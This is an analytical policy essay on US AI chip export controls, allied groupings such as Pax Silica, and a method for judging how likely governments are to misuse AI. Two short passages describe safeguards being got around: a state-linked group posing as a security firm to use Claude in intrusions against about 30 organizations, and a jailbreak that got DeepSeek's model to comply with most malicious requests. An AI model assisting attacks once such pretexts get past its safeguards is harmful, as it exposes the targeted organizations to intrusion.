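According to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a legal decision by the auditing office of Congress, the Diffusion rule was still legally in effect in May 2026, although Commerce had announced that it would not enforce it. GAO also concluded that this announcement was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress. Commerce disagreed, arguing that it had only taken a first step toward a replacement. The law therefore still required licenses for sales to foreign buyers, whose only protection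 was a policy that officials could change without notice.

Commerce sent a draft replacement to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it on 13 March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The draft set requirements by order size. Orders of up to 1,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips would have received quick approval, according to Tom's Hardware's *US gov't revokes controversial AI hardware export rule*, which relays Reuters. Buyers of medium-sized clusters would have had to seek permission before applying, disclose how they would use the chips and let American inspectors in. For 200,000 chips or more under one organization in one country, the buyer's government would have had to give national security assurances, and the operator would have had to invest in AI infrastructure in the United States.

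The draft's investment condition was based on agreements with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which had reportedly agreed to invest a dollar in the United States for each dollar they spent on AI infrastructure at home. Extending that requirement to other countries would have roughly doubled the cost of a large project. An American official told Reuters that the draft had never got beyond an early stage.

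Sorting by cluster size has two advantages. Only a large cluster can train a frontier model, and no country has to be told that it is second-tier. But the investment condition tests only whether the buyer is rich, so a government that planned to use its chips for repression could meet it as easily as any other.

The formal repeal took effect on 19 November 2026 as part of a new rule on rented computing power, ten months after a separate change for China.

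### Chips for China

In January 2026 BIS made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China, the target of all the earlier controls. Under the *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), officials decide case by case on exports to China and Macau of chips up to about the level of Nvidia's H200 or AMD's MI325X. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Exports of more powerful chips still face a presumption of denial, as do exports of chips within these limits to Russia or Iran.

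Several of the required certifications protect American customers. The exporter must show that the sale will not delay any American order and that chip factories will not divert capacity from production for the United States. Total exports of a given chip to China, measured in processing performance, may not exceed half of what American customers have received.

The other certifications concern the buyer. The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use, describe the physical security at the site and obtain the buyer's procedures for screening its own customers. It must also name every intended remote user from China, Russia and six other places. A buyer that rents out computing power needs BIS's approval to give model weights trained on the chips to anyone not disclosed in the license. An independent laboratory in the United States tests a sample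 from each shipment to check that the chips are no faster than the exporter claims.

The rule for China does not list human rights among its requirements. The certification excludes national police forces and intelligence agencies, because American regulations count them as military users, and companies on the Entity List, Washington's list of foreign organizations that need a license for American goods. It would not obviously exclude an unlisted private company that runs surveillance cameras for a city. BIS had written wording on censorship and unlawful surveillance for data centers in countries such as India and Brazil, but the rule for China has no similar wording, although by most accounts the risk of such use is greater there. Officials can still consider that risk when they decide a case, but they are not required to.

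The rule also kept a restriction based on where a company is headquartered, which applies even to its data centers in other countries. A Chinese company can get a case-by-case review if it applies for H200 chips for its data center in Shanghai, but BIS presumes denial if the same chips are for a data center in Malaysia. This makes more sense as a way to keep track of the chips than as a way to limit what the Chinese state could do with them, since the state has more power over a building in Shanghai. BIS also presumes denial for chips that reach China from a third country, so every chip sold under the new policy should leave from the United States, where a laboratory can test it and officials can count it.

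BIS expected the change to bring about 100 more license applications a year.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company that cannot import chips may still rent time on them in someone else's data center. For years BIS advised that providing computing capacity was not an export, because only data crosses a border. But under a rule it released on 16 November 2026, a supplier now needs a license if it knows that a data center anywhere in the world will provide more than 12 million TPP, or about 750 H100s, to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country.

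This applies in London as much as in Kuala Lumpur. It can also apply to chips that a data center installed long ago if the operator later starts renting them to such a company, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). Operators that already had such customers got 90 days to obtain a license. If a data center won't tell its supplier who its customers are, the supplier must treat that as a warning sign and resolve it before shipping. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) puts this more strongly, saying that the supplier is presumed to know of a forbidden use.

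The rule's legal basis is uncertain. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed new authority to regulate remote access. BIS also, unusually, announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed and written the rule, and WilmerHale reads this as a sign of disagreement inside the government. Countries that rely on stable American export policy also have to take that disagreement into account.

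The rule also extended the list of countries for which chip exports need a license, which previously included about 40 countries, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil because it said they present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", meaning that chips sent there may end up with somebody else. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt but must report every month. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also reports a new license requirement for the United Arab Emirates, except for transactions that involve only preapproved entities.

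Diversion is a matter of conduct, so a country can do something about it. Malaysia's trade minister had said days earlier that data centers there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. BIS also left itself a way to add more countries, and Commerce threatened import restrictions for those that tolerate evasion. Whether or not such limits slow anyone down, one advantage of using diversion as a criterion is that a buyer can gather evidence against the charge.

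The three tiers, the validated data centers and their human rights conditions, and the license requirement for model weights all ended with the Diffusion rule. The published control list therefore no longer has a specific entry for the weights of advanced models. Exporters are not necessarily free to send them, however, since Commerce relied on older, more general law when it restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026.

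### Pax Silica

The Trump administration rejected tiers and instead uses Pax Silica, a supply-chain group it launched in December 2025, to identify the countries it wants to work with. ITIF (2026), a Washington technology policy think tank, lists seven founding signatories: the United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. By August 2026, the group had 25 signatories. Thirty-five countries have signed a separate document, the AI Opportunity Statement, and countries can sign either one without the other.

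The founding *Pax Silica Declaration* is about prosperity, reliable supplies and economic security. Membership has grown to include Argentina, Costa Rica, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Philippines and Qatar (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026), and the European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June (European Commission, *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean reports the usual criticisms that the group is non-binding, unfocused and centered on the United States, and that it leaves out important countries such as Canada and Mexico. He still considers it the best-placed grouping of its kind.

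In November 2026 ten members went further and signed the San Francisco Declaration: the United States, Australia, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Britain. Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reprints the text. In it, the signatories declare that they share an understanding of what needs protection, and they define two categories.

The first is sensitive technology, which includes goods, software, materials and knowledge whose theft or transfer to "hostile actors" would give them a meaningful military or intelligence advantage, or economic leverage over the signatories. The second is critical infrastructure, which covers ports, communications, energy and the digital platforms that coordinate them. The signatories also plan working groups, with five proposed topics that include the security of AI systems and "safe harbors" for supply chains.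 The text refers to AI as "super intelligence", though according to a footnote, the term just means artificial intelligence for some participants.

The declaration calls for help in keeping technology away from outsiders. It does not identify the hostile actors or name China, although China's foreign ministry responded by objecting to closed and exclusive groupings, according to VOA. It also does not mention elections, courts, surveillance or the rights of people in the signatory countries, and it does not promise signatories chips or models. It is reasonable to ask partners to secure the technology they receive, and doing so is part of being a responsible actor, but a government could do it perfectly and still use its own chips to monitor dissidents.

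### Early access to the strongest models

The chip rules are public, but the administration finalized its framework for giving trusted partners early access under Executive Order 14409 in August 2026 without publishing it. Whether it should publish the framework is disputed.

One argument for keeping part of such a framework secret is that if the government published the exact level of hacking ability at which it restricts a model, a developer could train its model to score just below that level, and a foreign intelligence service would learn what American testers can measure. This argument is weaker for the conditions a partner has to meet. BIS published its requirements for data centers, including the guards' response time, and a company that read them learned how to become safer. A Japanese power company that wants early access to a model to patch its own systems has no similar list of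 requirements. If it is turned down, it can't tell whether the reason was its security, its ownership or its government's trade policy.

Britain's AI Security Institute is the clearest example of a foreign public body with early access. The White House asked companies to cut it off, then changed its mind about two weeks later. British courts, British espionage law and the institute's own security are very unlikely to have worsened and recovered in that time, so the decision probably did not reflect a change in how trustworthy Britain is. Access depended on both the companies and the American government. The companies had offered it, though the institute had no general right to it under American law, and they withdrew it when the government asked.

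The June order against Anthropic was blunter still, since it treated allied and hostile countries alike and covered the company's foreign employees in the United States. For a few weeks, nationality mattered more for using a hosted model than it ever had for buying a chip, because the chip rules had put the 18 allies in their own category.

### Rules that companies set themselves

AI companies sorted countries before governments did. OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a list of supported countries and regions, and neither includes mainland China. A list based on location is easy to get round, because a company from an excluded country can open a subsidiary in Singapore and sign up from there.

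In September 2025 Anthropic began refusing customers that are more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in an unsupported region, wherever the customer operates. A Singapore software firm that is 60 percent owned by a Beijing company would be refused. A 40 percent stake would fall below the threshold, but Anthropic's terms also cover other structures that put a customer under the control of an unsupported region.

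Anthropic's reasoning resembles the telecom criteria. It argued that the companies it refuses to serve may be legally required to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their own preferences, and that they could use its models to develop competing ones through distillation. Anthropic has a commercial interest in preventing distillation, but it also gives up revenue by refusing these customers.

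The headquarters test in the American chip rules and Anthropic's ownership test share a weakness, which is that they check who could give a customer orders but not whether anyone does. They will turn away a Chinese-owned hospital supplier in Spain and admit a Spanish company that sells spyware to dictators, unless another rule excludes it. Anthropic has such a rule in its usage policy, which forbids certain kinds of surveillance and censorship for every customer. This is an end-use control, and Anthropic can enforce it because customers use its models through hosted access.

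### Alliance or democracy?

Freedom House also sorts the countries it scores into Free, Partly Free and Not Free. Its 2025 edition covers 2024, the last full year before the Diffusion rule, and rates all 18 allies as Free. Of the ten countries that signed in San Francisco, it rates six as Free (the United States, Australia, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Britain), two as Partly Free (India and Singapore) and two as Not Free (Qatar and the Emirates). The ratings are older than the declaration, but Qatar and the Emirates score too low for a newer edition to plausibly rate them as Free.

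It is doubtful that the Biden administration used democracy as its criterion, although it can look as if it did and the Trump administration then dropped it. Rich American allies are nearly all democracies, so a list of close allies would look much the same as a list of favored democracies. The countries left out of the top tier are more informative. Freedom House rated more than 80 countries as Free, so over 60 countries were democratic by that measure but were not in the top tier.

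Military alliances don't explain the list either. Nineteen of NATO's 32 members, including Poland, Portugal and the Baltic states, were in the middle tier, as were 17 of the 27 EU members. Ireland and Taiwan were in the top tier, although Ireland belongs to no military alliance and the United States has no defense treaty with Taiwan. A Free rating seems to have been close to a requirement for the top tier, but most of the selection depended on something else. That could plausibly have been usefulness to American export controls, since the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan all matter a great deal to chip production, but this would not explain why New Zealand was in the top tier.

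The San Francisco list is easier to interpret. Four of the nine American partners, Australia, Japan, South Korea and Britain, came from the old top tier, and the other five came from the middle tier. The United States has treaty commitments to defend only those four, so "alignment" describes the group better than "alliance". Democracy was not a condition for joining, since the group includes Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. Canada, a NATO member that is rated Free and was in the top tier, did not sign, though it may not have wanted to.

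| Country | Freedom House, 2025 edition | Diffusion tier, January 2025 | Signed in San Francisco, November 2026 | New chip license requirement, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Free | Top | Yes | No |
| France | Free | Top | No | No |
| Canada | Free | Top | No | No |
| Israel | Free | Middle | Yes | No |
| Brazil | Free | Middle | No | Yes |
| India | Partly Free | Middle | Yes | No |
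| Singapore | Partly Free | Middle | Yes | Yes |
| Qatar | Not Free | Middle | Yes | No |
| United Arab Emirates | Not Free | Middle | Yes | Yes, except for preapproved entities |
| China | Not Free | Bottom | No | Already restricted |

The last two columns don't match, so alignment with Washington doesn't guarantee access to chips. Singapore and the Emirates signed a declaration of common cause on 15 November, and four days later both faced a new license requirement for American chips. Israel also signed, but Holland & Knight notes that Israeli chip designers cannot qualify as "authorized" under the same rule and face immediate disruption unless they already have another form of approval. Washington evidently chooses its partners by one criterion and decides what to ship them by another, the risk that chips will leak to China. A data center's customer list is a better predictor of whether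 it will get its chips than its government's place in either group.

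## Judging how likely a government is to misuse AI

Assessors should judge separately how likely a government is to use AI to repress its own people, entrench its rulers or coerce other countries. Some governments are likely to do one of these and unlikely to do another, so a single misuse score per country would omit much of what an assessor needs to know.

Repression at home and coercion abroad also leave different kinds of evidence. Repression shows up in police procurement notices, arrest records, leaked software and the testimony of former detainees. Evidence of coercion comes mostly from outside the country, when foreign companies find intruders in their networks, exiles get threats, or AI developers notice users asking for help with such operations.

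Entrenchment is the hardest misuse to spot because the tools may look harmless. A ruler who wants to stay in office needs to know who is organizing against him and to overcome the judges, officials and journalists who could stop him. A database that merges tax, health and passport records helps him do this, even if civil servants built it to pay benefits faster. The best evidence of entrenchment is therefore how rulers treat elections, courts and the press, with or without AI. The risk of the extreme case, a coup in which AI does the work of soldiers and officials who might have refused, depends mainly on oversight.

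The Moscow metro shows how one system can serve two of these purposes. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) describes Sfera, a facial-recognition system that the authorities introduced to make it easier for passengers to pay. By 2022, police had used Sfera to identify 141 residents and detain them for taking part in protests. Many former protesters also reported arrests just before major holidays, when no protest had yet begun. The arrests punished dissent, and the timing of those before holidays suggests that police also wanted to prevent it, which helps keep rulers in power. Sfera doesn't show whether Russia would use AI against other countries. To judge that, an assessor would have to look at Russian hacking and military operations.

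### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best-known statistical work on AI and repression is *AI-tocracy* (2023), by the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman. It is somewhat old and concerns cameras rather than language models. The paper compares about 9,300 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a database of news reports, with almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. Local authorities bought more facial recognition and more high-resolution cameras in the quarter after unrest in their area.

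It is harder to show that the purchases worked, because places that buy cameras differ from places that don't. The economists therefore used the weather, which affects how much people protest. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that normally favored protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The economists acknowledged that they could not measure the technology's effect on unrest directly.

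The companies gained too. In the two years after winning a government contract, a facial-recognition company produced about 49 percent more software than before, including products for commercial customers. Repression and innovation therefore supported each other, which is evidence against the idea that a repressive state will fall behind in AI.

A companion paper, *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), covers 1,636 deals in which companies sold AI to 136 importing countries. Chinese companies made 201 deals for facial recognition and American ones made 128. Autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy surveillance AI from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. American AI exports did not show this pattern. The purchases also coincided with a decline in the buyers' institutions, but they may not have caused it, since a government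 that is already cracking down may also buy surveillance AI.

These studies are useful to an assessor mostly for their method. Governments rarely announce that they want to suppress dissent, but the dates of their purchases are often public, and a police force's purchase of surveillance tools right after protests is some evidence of that motive. The evidence is weak on its own because democracies also buy security technology after a crisis, and the studies include no comparable data on, say, French or American police.

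### Similar systems under different governments

Sania and colleagues come closer to comparing regimes. They traced six AI systems, one each from the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia, through ten stages, from the original idea to the system's current state. Their sources included procurement notices, technical audits, leaked screenshots and testimony from people the systems had affected. They found that the features that enable authoritarian practices did not divide neatly between democracies and autocracies, though they had expected large differences.

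In the United States, the company Flock Safety has a network of license-plate cameras in more than 6,000 cities. Police must record why they search it, but investigators found entries too vague to audit. Informal data sharing has also given federal agencies a way around state laws. In Britain, 13 police forces use vans with live facial recognition, and auditors from the University of Essex noted that the operators have considerable discretion.

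China's Integrated Joint Operations Platform combines medical, biometric, location and utility data on the Uyghur minority in Xinjiang. Officials can enter whether someone has donated to a mosque. The cameras around it are sophisticated, but investigators found that simple rules, with no machine learning, determine whom the police detain.

Both democratic and autocratic governments merge databases, exempt the police from rules and set up audits that catch nothing. I don't conclude from this that regime type is irrelevant, and neither do Sania and colleagues.

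Xinjiang's police used their platform for mass detention, while the British vans led to nothing comparable. The researchers looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work. They also chose systems with enough public documentation in English, so the six cases are not evidence of how common such abuse is in any kind of country.

The cases differ most clearly in what happened after someone found a problem. Amsterdam tested SlimmeCheck, a program for detecting welfare fraud, and found that it wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch citizenship more often than others. The city dropped it after a series of bias audits. It is the only one of the six systems that officials formally shut down, and the American and British systems are still expanding, so democracy made correction possible but did not guarantee it.

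None of the six depends on frontier AI, so withholding the best models would not have stopped them. But a frontier model could add labor. Cameras can record a whole city, but someone still has to read the messages, follow up the leads and write the reports. A government that can hand this work to a model needs fewer willing officials.

### Newer evidence on China

*The Party's AI* (December 2025), a more recent report, covers language models. It describes how Chinese models censor politically sensitive images as well as text, and how AI tools are used in policing, courts and prisons. It also describes efforts to build models for minority languages such as Uyghur and Tibetan, which would let the authorities monitor conversations that few of their staff can read. Its publisher, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), is a think tank that gets much of its money from the Australian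 government. The report is good evidence of intent and infrastructure, but weaker evidence of how well the tools work.

AI developers can see what customers ask hosted models to do, which outside researchers usually cannot. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that it had banned accounts with apparent links to Chinese government entities. One user had asked for help with a proposal for a system to track the movements of Uyghurs and other people classed as high-risk. In February 2026, OpenAI described an account linked to Chinese law enforcement. Its user had asked for help with a campaign against Japan's prime minister and had uploaded reports on operations against dissidents abroad.

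In November 2025, Anthropic reported a case of coercion abroad in which a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to try to break into about 30 organizations around the world, succeeding in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 percent of the work. The attackers had got past its safeguards partly by posing as a security company doing legitimate tests. China denied involvement, and some outside security researchers complained that Anthropic had published too little technical detail to check the claim.

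These reports have a built-in bias. Both companies compete with Chinese developers and gain from restrictions on them. Neither company can see what people do with open-weight models on their own machines. An American agency that wants surveillance software can sign a contract with a developer, so its use would never appear in a list of banned accounts. The reports are useful evidence that particular Chinese agencies tried particular things, but not that China misuses AI more than governments whose use the companies don't report.

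### Ratings for six countries

Democracy ratings help assess the risk of the first two harms, since rulers who face independent courts and a working legislature find it harder to repress people or entrench themselves. V-Dem's *Judicial constraints on the executive index* (2015) measures whether the executive respects the constitution and complies with court rulings, and whether judges can act independently. A matching legislative index measures whether the legislature and other bodies question and investigate the executive.

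The country table in V-Dem's *Democracy Report 2026* combines these two indices with equality before the law and individual liberty into a "liberal component". The report gives the two indices separately only for the United States, but the dataset behind it has them for every country.

| Country | V-Dem liberal democracy score, 2025 | V-Dem liberal component, 2025 | Freedom House status, 2025 edition |
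|---|---|---|---|
| France | 0.80 ± 0.05 | 0.94 ± 0.03 | Free |
| United Kingdom | 0.69 ± 0.05 | 0.90 ± 0.03 | Free |
| United States | 0.57 ± 0.05 | 0.75 ± 0.06 (judicial 0.84, legislative 0.61) | Free |
| India | 0.26 ± 0.03 | 0.58 ± 0.07 | Partly Free |
| United Arab Emirates | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.26 ± 0.06 | Not Free |
| China | 0.04 ± 0.01 | 0.14 ± 0.04 | Not Free |

The margins are one standard deviation, which corresponds roughly to V-Dem's 68 percent range (0.51 to 0.62 for the American liberal democracy score). Doubling them gives a range of about 95 percent. Britain then overlaps with both France and the United States, and the Emirates overlap with China, but India still does not overlap with the countries above and below it. An assessor should therefore put little weight on Britain's lead over the United States, but can safely treat the United States and India as different.

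The American figures also show why the total can mislead. V-Dem estimates that American courts still constrain the president fairly well, but that Congress is a much weaker constraint. The rating for courts is more relevant to the risk of unlawful surveillance of citizens, and the rating for Congress to the risk of a secret military program.

Elections matter most in judging the risk of entrenchment, but the American score is out of date on them. V-Dem rates election-specific indicators only in election years, so the 2025 score still uses ratings of the 2024 elections.

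The main criticism of expert ratings is that the experts' mood may have changed more than actual conditions have. In 2024 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that more objective measures, such as how often incumbents lose elections, showed little global decline in democracy. Knutsen and other V-Dem researchers replied that they saw no evidence of a bias that changes over time (summarized in the encyclopedia entry *V Dem Democracy Indices*). The dispute is about trends, so it hardly affects a comparison between France and China in the same year.

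Of the countries in the table, India is the one for which the choice of rating matters most. V-Dem classifies it as an autocracy, but Freedom House's *Freedom in the World 2026* (2026) gives it the full four points for how it chooses its head of government. The World Justice Project, which measures the rule of law, ranked India 62nd of 143 countries in 2025 for constraints on government powers, in the better half of the list. Indian officials have long objected that such ratings depend on the opinions of a few anonymous experts. They have an interest in saying so, but the ratings differ enough that an assessor who used only one would mostly determine India's result by choosing it.

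Raters also disagree about the world as a whole. Democracy Without Borders reports that the Economist Intelligence Unit counted 80 full and flawed democracies in 2025, up from 77, while V-Dem described 2025 as a year of decline. They agree about the United States, where all three evaluations that Pew Research Center compared, including V-Dem's, showed democracy weakening, with notable declines in 2025.

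### Amodei's ranking

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from 26 January 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives his own ranking of the actors who might use powerful AI to seize or keep power. They might do so through autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, propaganda or superior strategic planning. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) recommended the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings.

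He puts the Chinese Communist Party first. China is second only to the United States in AI, its government is autocratic, and it already runs a high-tech surveillance state, so it has the shortest path to what he calls AI-enabled totalitarianism. He adds that the Chinese people would probably suffer most.

Democracies with leading AI industries come second. Amodei wants them to have strong AI for defense, but he worries that because so few people are needed to operate these tools, a government could bypass the safeguards that normally stop armies and intelligence agencies from acting against citizens. He notes that these safeguards are already eroding in some democracies.

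Amodei ranks autocracies with large data centers third. They don't develop frontier models, but could seize the data centers that foreign companies build on their territory and run models there. He ranks AI companies last because, although they have computing power, expertise and daily contact with millions of users, they lack the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state. He admits that this is an awkward subject for the head of an AI company.

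The order makes sense only as a ranking of possible damage. If it ranked actors by how likely they are to misuse AI, the ratings would put the Emirates above France or Britain. Amodei puts leading democracies higher because they can do more with AI. An assessor should judge the likelihood of misuse separately from the damage it could do. A small autocracy may be very likely to monitor dissidents with a chatbot even if it couldn't use one to threaten its neighbors.

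Amodei also has a stake in the ranking. Limits on China would hold back Anthropic's competitors, and the ranking puts AI companies, including Anthropic, last. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, his central demand is that democracies use AI only in ways that don't make them more like their autocratic adversaries. That would restrict some of Anthropic's own customers. But The Decoder also reports that critics accuse the company of stoking fear to limit competition, and that others point to its $200 million Pentagon contract and its partnership with Palantir, a software company that helps American immigration authorities track migrants.

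His reasons for putting China first are strongest on repression and entrenchment, where there is a long record. They are weaker on coercion abroad, because how a government treats its own people is not enough to show how it will treat others.

### Does repression at home predict danger abroad?

The record of war gives little support to a simple link between democracy and restraint abroad. China's last large war was against Vietnam in 1979, and since then the United States and Britain, both democracies, have invaded Iraq. Free elections clearly don't keep a country from using force abroad. But the comparison is too crude to settle whether democracies are safer, since China has meanwhile put military pressure on Taiwan and hacked foreign governments and companies on a large scale.

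Democratic oversight mostly protects a country's own people. The United States, Britain and France all give their intelligence agencies wider powers over foreigners' communications than over those of their own residents. Lavender, an Israeli military system that Sania and colleagues examined, marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. According to investigative reports, it had an error rate of about 10 percent, and analysts often spent only 20 seconds on each target, to check that the target was a man. The Israeli military says that its analysts verify each target against international law. Freedom House rates Israel as Free, but the people whom Lavender marked could not vote in Israeli elections.

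Governments that silence critics at home often pursue those who leave. Freedom House recorded 1,219 physical attacks and other direct acts of repression across borders between 2014 and 2024, and attributed more of them to China than to any other government. Reuters reported in 2019 that the United Arab Emirates had hired former American intelligence operatives, who hacked the phones of activists and foreign officials. A record of repression at home is therefore a warning for exiles and the countries that host them, but it is much weaker evidence that a government would attack a power grid.

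The other reason concerns oversight. *American Backsliding?* summarizes Williams's own research on when leaders who favor military force start international conflicts. He found that constraints on leaders reduce the effect of this preference, and that strong legislative oversight, rather than democracy itself, accounts for most of the reduction. This is one researcher's conference paper, and it concerns conflict between states rather than AI. If the finding holds up, the legislative score would be a better guide to the danger a government poses abroad than the overall democracy score, and the American figure of 0.61 would deserve more attention than the country's Free rating.

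India shows why the two judgments need separate evidence. In 2023, Canada accused Indian agents of involvement in the killing of a Sikh activist in Canada, an accusation India has rejected. American prosecutors later charged a former Indian official over a plot to kill another Sikh activist in New York. An assessor would not learn about these cases from V-Dem's or Freedom House's scores.

### A procedure

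An assessment should begin with the agency that would receive the capability. Suppose a country's interior ministry asks for hosted access to a frontier model to summarize public opinion on social media. The country had large protests last year and has an election in 14 months.

1. *Capability.* The assessor asks what the model would let the ministry do that it cannot do already. An open-weight model can sort posts by political opinion, so refusing access would not prevent that. A frontier model might also work out who is behind anonymous accounts, or find flaws in the phones of opposition politicians, and those abilities deserve most of the attention.

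2. *Motive.* The protests and the coming election give the government a reason to want a list of its opponents. The timing of the request counts as evidence too, particularly if the ministry has bought other surveillance tools since the protests.

3. *Record.* The assessor looks for past cases of each harm separately and, as under the EU's arms criteria, gives most weight to this ministry's own use of similar tools. The assessor also notes how likely it is that past abuse would have come to light.

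4. *Existing infrastructure.* A summary of public opinion is fairly harmless on its own, and much less so if the ministry can link it to phone records, identity cards and cameras. The law matters as much as the equipment. Russia's 2022 law on biometric data exempts intelligence and law enforcement from its limits, which left nothing to stop the police from using a payment system to find protesters.

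5. *What would change the judgment.* The assessor writes this down before the decision, while nobody has a stake in defending it. In the invented case, a link between the ministry's system and the police database would raise the estimate of repression at home, and a postponed election would raise the estimate of entrenchment. A threat against an exile based on the model's output would raise the estimate of coercion abroad. An independent audit with published results would lower the first estimate, especially if the ministry then dropped a tool that had failed, as Amsterdam did. A new promise from the minister would not be enough.

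The assessment produces three judgments, each with a level of confidence. For this ministry, the risk of repression might be high, the risk of entrenchment moderate but rising as the election approaches, and the risk of coercion abroad low. Confidence in the last judgment would be low because nobody has looked for evidence. On that basis, a supplier could reasonably refuse the ministry and still let the country's hospitals use the same model.

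## When misuse risk justifies restricting a whole country

A supplier that refuses a model to an interior ministry can still serve the country's hospitals. A country-specific restriction cuts off the hospitals too, so it takes more to justify than evidence that one agency would misuse AI. The argument for it has four premises:

- **Misuse:** the government would probably use the capability for repression, entrenchment or coercion.
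- **Delay:** the restriction would keep the government from getting the capability for long enough to matter.
- **No narrower remedy:** controls on particular agencies, companies or uses would fail.
- **Cost:** the restriction would do less harm than it prevents.

The argument holds only if all four conditions are met. Even if a government is certain to misuse a model, refusing to supply it is pointless when the government can download an equally good one. Refusing a whole country is also excessive if the supplier could stop the misuse by closing a few accounts.

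Nearly all the debate is about China, which is the hardest country to delay because it builds its own models. A small autocracy with no AI industry would be much easier to delay, but only if Chinese suppliers also refused to sell to it. Restrictions therefore tend to work best against governments that could do the least damage abroad.

### Anthropic's case for restricting China

The strongest statement of the case is Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (May 2026), which describes two possible worlds. In one, the United States has closed the gaps in its export controls, and by 2028 its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. In the other, it has left the gaps open, and Chinese models are only a few months behind.

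Anthropic argues that powerful AI could let autocrats rule without willing officials. It also cites its own model, Claude Mythos Preview, which can find software flaws and combine them into an attack without human help. Anthropic says that if a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it against American infrastructure before anyone else had one.

The argument about delay depends on chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts Huawei's total output of AI computing power at 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. With more compute, a developer can run more experiments, find better algorithms, and use its models for more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic therefore expects a lead in chips to grow into a lasting lead in AI.

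Chinese models are close behind despite the controls, which Anthropic attributes to smuggled chips, rented data centers abroad and distillation through thousands of fraudulent accounts. It wants Washington to shut down all three. This explanation is convenient for supporters of the controls, who can treat a wide gap as success and a narrow one as proof of leaks, but it can be tested. In November 2026 the United States restricted the renting of chips abroad, which Anthropic had complained about in May. If officials enforce the new rule and Anthropic is right, the gap should widen over the next year or two.

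Anthropic argues that a large lead would be safer than a close race, because in a close race companies skip tests and governments hesitate to regulate. It adds that only three of 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of 2025. In an American government test, DeepSeek's R1-0528 model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models. These figures are fairly old, and they are evidence of developers' carelessness, not of a government's plans. Chip controls also can't undo the release of weights that DeepSeek has already published.

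Anthropic would profit from its proposals, which would hold back its Chinese competitors, protect its models from copying and help it sell abroad. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, makes this objection at length and notes that DeepSeek's models cost a small fraction of what Anthropic's do. However, it expressly sets aside the merits of the proposals. A company can be right about proposals that benefit it, so the useful evidence comes from people who don't share its interest.

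The critics mostly don't dispute the misuse premise. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, replied to Anthropic in ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He shares the concern about surveillance but doubts that Chinese progress in AI would entrench repression around the world, a fear he compares to the old hope that the internet would spread democracy. He also concedes that Chinese rules on reporting software flaws might give the government early access to flaws that a model like Mythos finds, although the rules are ambiguous. His main objections concern delay and cost.

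Cai Cuihong, a professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, disputes the premise that restrictions delay China's AI development. In Guancha.cn's interview *The Evolution of U.S. Technology Policy toward China* (2026), she says that years of chip restrictions have failed to stop Chinese models from approaching the frontier. She describes Nvidia as favoring controls on only the most advanced chips. Nvidia has a commercial interest in that position because it sells the less advanced ones.

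### How far behind is China?

Anthropic estimates the American lead at several months or more but acknowledges that such estimates are uncertain. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Cai, who has no obvious reason to flatter American companies, also accepts that Chinese models trail and notes that Moonshot AI acknowledges this in its technical report on Kimi K3.

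Most open-weight developers are Chinese, so the lag between Chinese and American models matters for other countries too. A government that cannot get the best American model can usually download one that is some months behind it, and no restriction on that government will change this.

It is harder to say how much of the lag comes from the controls. China might trail by seven months even without them, because it also has less money to spend. Cai cites a Stanford estimate that private AI investment in the United States was about 23 times China's in 2025, though this excludes China's large public funds. Crediting the controls requires evidence that a shortage of chips is what holds Chinese developers back.

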